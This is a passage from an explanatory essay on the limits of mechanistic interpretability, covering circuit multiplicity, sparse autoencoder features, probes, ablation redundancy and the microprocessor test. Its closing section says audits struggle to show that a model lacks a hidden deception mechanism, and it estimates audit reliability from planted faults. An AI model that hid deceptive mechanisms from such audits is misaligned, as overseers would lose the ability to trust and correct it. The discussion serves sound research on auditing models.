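These are toy networks, and one result counts against extrapolating from them. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model has to perform many tasks with the same units, which may rule out many explanations. But the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits.

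Having several explanations is often harmless. Two formulations of classical mechanics, for example, posit different basic quantities but predict the same motions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that every interpretation depends on a chosen level of abstraction, so no network can have only one. But Méloux and colleagues held that level fixed, and their explanations still differed on which unit does what.

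In language models, circuits that look different may do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The models' task was to copy the item that had followed a sequence earlier in the text. The researchers' program deleted connections that had little effect on the output, and it kept different connections for text made of rare words than for text made of common ones. Yet connections found with one kind of word also helped with other kinds, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also trained networks that used two different rules, and their tests detected the difference.

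*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports the opposite result, that varying seven kinds of choice an analyst could reasonably make either way produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. A researcher who has extracted one circuit therefore cannot assume that a colleague's different-looking circuit describes the same computation. To address this, Makou and colleagues propose running each circuit under the conditions that produced the others.

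### No fixed list of features

Researchers often look for a language model's features with a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a layer's activations from a few features at a time:

features = *g*(encoder weights × activations + constants)

rebuilt activations = decoder weights × features + constants

As with the copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku, training penalises both errors and active features.

Each feature has a direction, the pattern of activations it adds when active. Researchers have to choose in advance how many features the autoencoder may have.

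Researchers had hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find the network's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether any size of autoencoder produces a complete list of features, none of which can be split further.

One study tested completeness by moving features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If the rebuilt activations improved, the feature carried information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. If they got worse, the smaller autoencoder already had that information and was now adding it twice. The study compared eight autoencoders for the language model GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and found that small ones missed some features. For example, 657 of the features in the 1,536-feature autoencoder had no close match in the 768-feature one, including a feature for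 the phrase "make sure".

Large autoencoders have a different problem, which is that the penalty for active features can favour representing combinations instead of their parts. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, an autoencoder with six features can give one to each colour and shape, so a blue square activates two. With nine features, it can give one to each combination, so a blue square activates only one. This lowers the penalty, although "blue square" is no more basic than "blue" and "square".

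Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It described 49,152 features using 2,304 shared parts, with about four parts per feature. A feature for Albert Einstein split into science, famous people, Germany, space and a few others, including words that start with a capital E. The breakdown is rough, since the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the feature directions. The study covered only two language models and no very large autoencoders, and some other method might still find basic units.

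Retina researchers had a similar problem when they counted types of ganglion cell, but they could check a proposed type against its mosaic. Nobody has found an equally independent check for features.

The random numbers at the start of training matter less than the number of features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 that differed only in those numbers. For each feature they calculated

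reappearance rate = (other autoencoders with a feature in nearly the same direction) / 95

The average was about 0.75. Many features appeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group appeared in almost none. The features that failed to reappear had little effect on the model's predictions and tended to respond to things like punctuation and word fragments. As a group, they also covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Similarly, two people can describe positions on the same floor using different directions, one using north and east and the other northeast and northwest.

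### Information that a network holds without using

Researchers often train a simple model, called a probe, to read a particular piece of information from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Similarly, a decoder fitted to ganglion cells measures what the brain could read from their spikes, which may differ from what it does read.

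Suppose one unit tracks the language of a text, another tracks its length, and the next layer computes 2 × language + 0 × length. A probe can read the length perfectly from the second unit, but changing that unit never changes the output.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found that small networks that process nested brackets, such as "( [ ] )", contained readable information that they barely used. To close brackets correctly, a network must track the most recent unclosed bracket. Probes could identify that bracket, as well as how deeply the brackets were nested and how far apart they were in the nesting. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking the network's attention to the most recent unclosed bracket ruined it.

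Language models have similar gaps. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which, when a model had answered wrongly, a probe of its last layer could recover the right answer 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could recover a concept's category from four models. In one of them, Qwen3 14B, changing the directions the probes had found often had little influence on the words the model predicted.

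A network can also use information that a probe can barely read, which makes it harder to show that a network doesn't use something. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined networks that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, the signals at the objects' positions influenced the answer, but a probe could barely read the count from them. In the last layer, a probe could easily read the count from the same positions, but changing the signals there made no difference to the answer.

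Probes can even succeed on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis that did not correct for the many comparisons found brain activity related to the people's emotions. The article describes a similar result in AI, in which a probe used the activations of a language model with random weights to tell positive from negative film reviews better than chance. It recommends also running every analysis on a randomised network to see how much of the result remains.

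Full access helps more with unused information than with any other problem in this section. Someone who can change any activation can test whether a network uses the information a probe has found, and the errors come from stopping at the probe without running that test. Few retina researchers could run the same test on a brain.

### What removing a part reveals

Interventions can also mislead when units are redundant. Suppose an output is on whenever at least one of two units is on, and both are currently on. Silencing either unit alone changes nothing, so an experimenter could easily conclude that neither matters, but silencing both turns the output off. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this kind of redundancy as the main reason experiments on large networks can support several incompatible accounts.

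The rest of a network can also compensate for a loss. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite experiments that removed attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one word to another. Later components partly made up for the missing heads, by an amount that varied with the text. Hu and colleagues compare this with zebra finches, which sing badly as soon as experimenters silence a certain brain region but recover after permanent damage to it. Permanent damage therefore makes the region look unimportant, while sudden silencing makes it look more important than it is because it also disrupts the regions that normally receive its signals.

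Silencing neurons can have a large, repeatable effect that suggests the wrong role for them. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a small language model to choose between two answers to questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero weakened its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on new questions. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with those from questions about other capitals, the answers barely changed. Their activations are nearly the same for every question, so they seem to supply a constant that later steps depend on, rather than hold the model's knowledge of capitals.

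A second experiment followed up a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire had removed 18 neurons from a large model, which then answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". To find out how many neurons such a change takes, Yavuz used three smaller models and copied the activations of 12 neurons from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" into the riddle. Yavuz did the same for other two-step questions and tried all 4,096 possible subsets of each group of 12.

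Changing all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. In the *Lion King* riddle, between four and eight neurons were enough, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough. This happened more often when the model had been unsure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff between sure and unsure after seeing some of the data. Calling the 12 neurons "the Scar circuit" would therefore be misleading in many of these cases, even though changing them changes the answer.

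### A microprocessor with no hidden parts

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried neuroscience's methods on a system that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502, a 1975 chip that ran early home computers and video games. A simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors and every wire at every moment, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. They used the start-up of the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the chip's behaviour.

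"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports what happened when each transistor in a simulated microprocessor was removed in turn and video games were run on it. In 1,565 cases all the games still started, and in 1,560 none did. Some of the remaining transistors were necessary for only one game, so a careless researcher could have concluded that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong. But the transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two digits, that one game happened to need during start-up and another did not.

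Other methods produced patterns familiar from neuroscience. Some transistors switched on most often at a particular screen brightness, although none that Jonas and Kording examined were directly related to brightness. Pairs of transistors were weakly correlated, while larger groups were far from independent, much as Schneidman and colleagues had found in the salamander retina. The chip's activity also had a frequency pattern that some researchers take as a sign of a critical point. When Jonas and Kording reduced the whole chip's activity to six signals, they recovered its clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Nothing they found amounted to the explanation taught in computer architecture courses, that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and moves or combines numbers in its registers.

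Some neuroscientists told Jonas that they had thought of the same test years earlier, and others that it attacked a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". A brain has spare circuits that can take over when others fail, and its program is not separate from its wiring. Evolution shaped the brain over millions of years, while a small team designed the chip. Sejnowski therefore saw no reason to expect methods made for one to work on the other.

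Artificial networks fall between the chip and the brain. Like the chip, they normally give the same response to the same input, and researchers can read every part. But they have redundant pathways, their program is in their weights, and nobody designed the steps they use. So several of Sejnowski's objections to the chip as a model of the brain are also reasons to expect an artificial network to be harder to understand than the chip.

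Another objection is that Jonas and Kording mostly applied standard analyses to activity during start-up and did not design tests of particular ideas. Barlow and Levick learned much more from two slits of light, because they had specific circuits in mind and chose stimuli to distinguish between them. Jonas and Kording partly agree. They write that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, and that someone who already suspected an adder could look for one. Their result shows that complete data and standard analyses were not enough, but not that a researcher with good hypotheses would have failed.

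In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposed a more relevant version of the test, in which researchers apply a neuroscience method to an artificial network, write down the account it suggests, and design an experiment that could prove the account wrong. Full access to the network lets them run that experiment. Nobody knows the correct account beforehand, which Lindsay considers an advantage because people who know the answer may steer a method towards it. If a method still produces no good explanation, its users can't blame an unrecorded brain region. Lindsay expected such work to teach neuroscientists that "the recording technology was never the only bottleneck".

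Earlier experiments on networks had already shown that a unit's selectivity, such as a strong response to one kind of image, is a poor guide to how much the network depends on it. Retina researchers have relied heavily on selectivity to name cells.

### What a known objective settles

People who build an artificial neural network know what they trained it to do, but no one has a similar record of what the retina is for. How much that knowledge helps depends on the question. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the steps it follows and the physical parts that carry them out. For example, we can know that a cash register adds without knowing whether it works in decimal or binary, or whether it uses gears or transistors.

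Training works on the whole network's error. In the basic method, each weight changes by

change in weight = −(step size) × (rise in total error per unit rise in the weight)

The formula contains no term for what an individual unit should do. Suppose the output is the sum of two units and the correct output is 4. All three of these invented networks have zero error:

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output | Output without unit 2 |
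|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | −2 | 4 | 6 |

Unit 2 supplies half the answer in the top row, does nothing in the middle row and corrects an overshoot in the bottom row. Removing it causes an error of 2 in both the top and bottom rows, although its roles there are opposite.

Training can also leave a network with information that its task does not require. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared language-processing networks whose task depended on a grammatical property, such as verb tense, with networks whose task did not. Probes could read the property about equally well from both. Researchers therefore can't use the objective to determine which of the things they find in a network serve a purpose.

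Knowing a system's objective also doesn't reveal the steps it uses to achieve it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small network that had learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. The network used a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would, and researchers understood its method only in retrospect. Optimists can fairly cite this example too, because the researchers did work out the method.

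Knowing a network's training objective removes one kind of dispute. Anyone can measure how much the training error rises when a part is missing, and nobody can object that the network was trained for something else. Theorists who argue about whether parasol cells are wasteful have no such agreed measure. But people also want to understand behaviour that the objective does not specify. He and colleagues, for instance, ask what function deception serves in a model's behaviour as a whole, and they think researchers have explored such questions too little.

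### From an effect to a mechanism

Sharkey and colleagues divide the work of taking a network apart into three steps: splitting it into components, describing what each one does, and testing the descriptions. The first step is already difficult because neurons, attention heads and layers are all poor units to split a network into. Single neurons and attention heads respond to mixtures of things, and some representations seem to spread over several layers. The paper's authors include researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so people building these methods also recognise the problem.

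Hu and colleagues concentrate on the reasoning that leads from a finding to a mechanism. They start from the warning that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it, and then ask them to settle five questions:

1. Is the neuron, feature or circuit under study the right unit? Researchers should treat this as a hypothesis and also look at larger and smaller units.
2. Does the network use the information? They should change it and see whether later steps change as expected.
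3. What operation does the part perform? They should state it in advance and predict which quantities will change and which will not.
4. How do the parts depend on one another?
5. What stays the same across inputs, training runs and networks?

The tracing of "Austin" from "Dallas" provides a fairly good answer to the third question, because it tested which features would change and which would not. It provides a weaker answer to the fifth, because it covered only one prompt.

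For the fourth, Hu and colleagues give an example from mice in which compensation helped reveal how the circuit works. Neurons on both sides of the brain become active before a mouse makes a planned movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to its earlier pattern, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not return before the movement was due. Each side can therefore hold the plan alone and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side would have shown that activity recovered, but not that the recovery depended on the other side.

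Hu and colleagues support their rules with examples but have not tested whether researchers who follow them make fewer mistakes. Lindsay's proposal offers a way to find out. The rules can exclude many rival explanations, but the small XOR networks show that several may pass even a strict causal test.

### Which claims the argument weakens

These obstacles barely affect claims about what an intervention does. Anyone with the weights can repeat the swap that changed "Austin" to "Sacramento", whether or not the features involved are the only correct way to divide up the network. Such a claim must specify the inputs it covers, because effects can vary between them. Yavuz's groups of neurons still had their effects when the riddles were reworded, but the effects were much weaker on other riddles.

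The claim that "this feature means X" is less secure. With a different number of features, the autoencoder might have split the feature or merged it with another. The texts that activate the feature may also be a poor guide to its effects later in the network. A narrower claim can still hold, which is that in this autoencoder the feature is active on certain texts and increasing it makes certain words more likely.

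The argument applies most strongly to claims that something is absent, such as the claim that a model has no hidden mechanism for deceiving its users. A probe may fail to find information that the network uses, and a redundant pathway may take over when researchers remove the one they know about. With full access, researchers can search very thoroughly, but they still have to decide what to search for.

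They can estimate how much a clean result is worth by planting faults in models and counting how many a method finds. Suppose that 10% of models have a certain kind of fault, and that the method never raises a false alarm. If it finds 70% of such faults, the chance that a model with a clean result is faulty is

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) ≈ 3%.

If it finds only 20%, the chance is about 8%, hardly better than before the test. The detection rate is based on faults that people planted, and faults that arise on their own during training may be harder to find.
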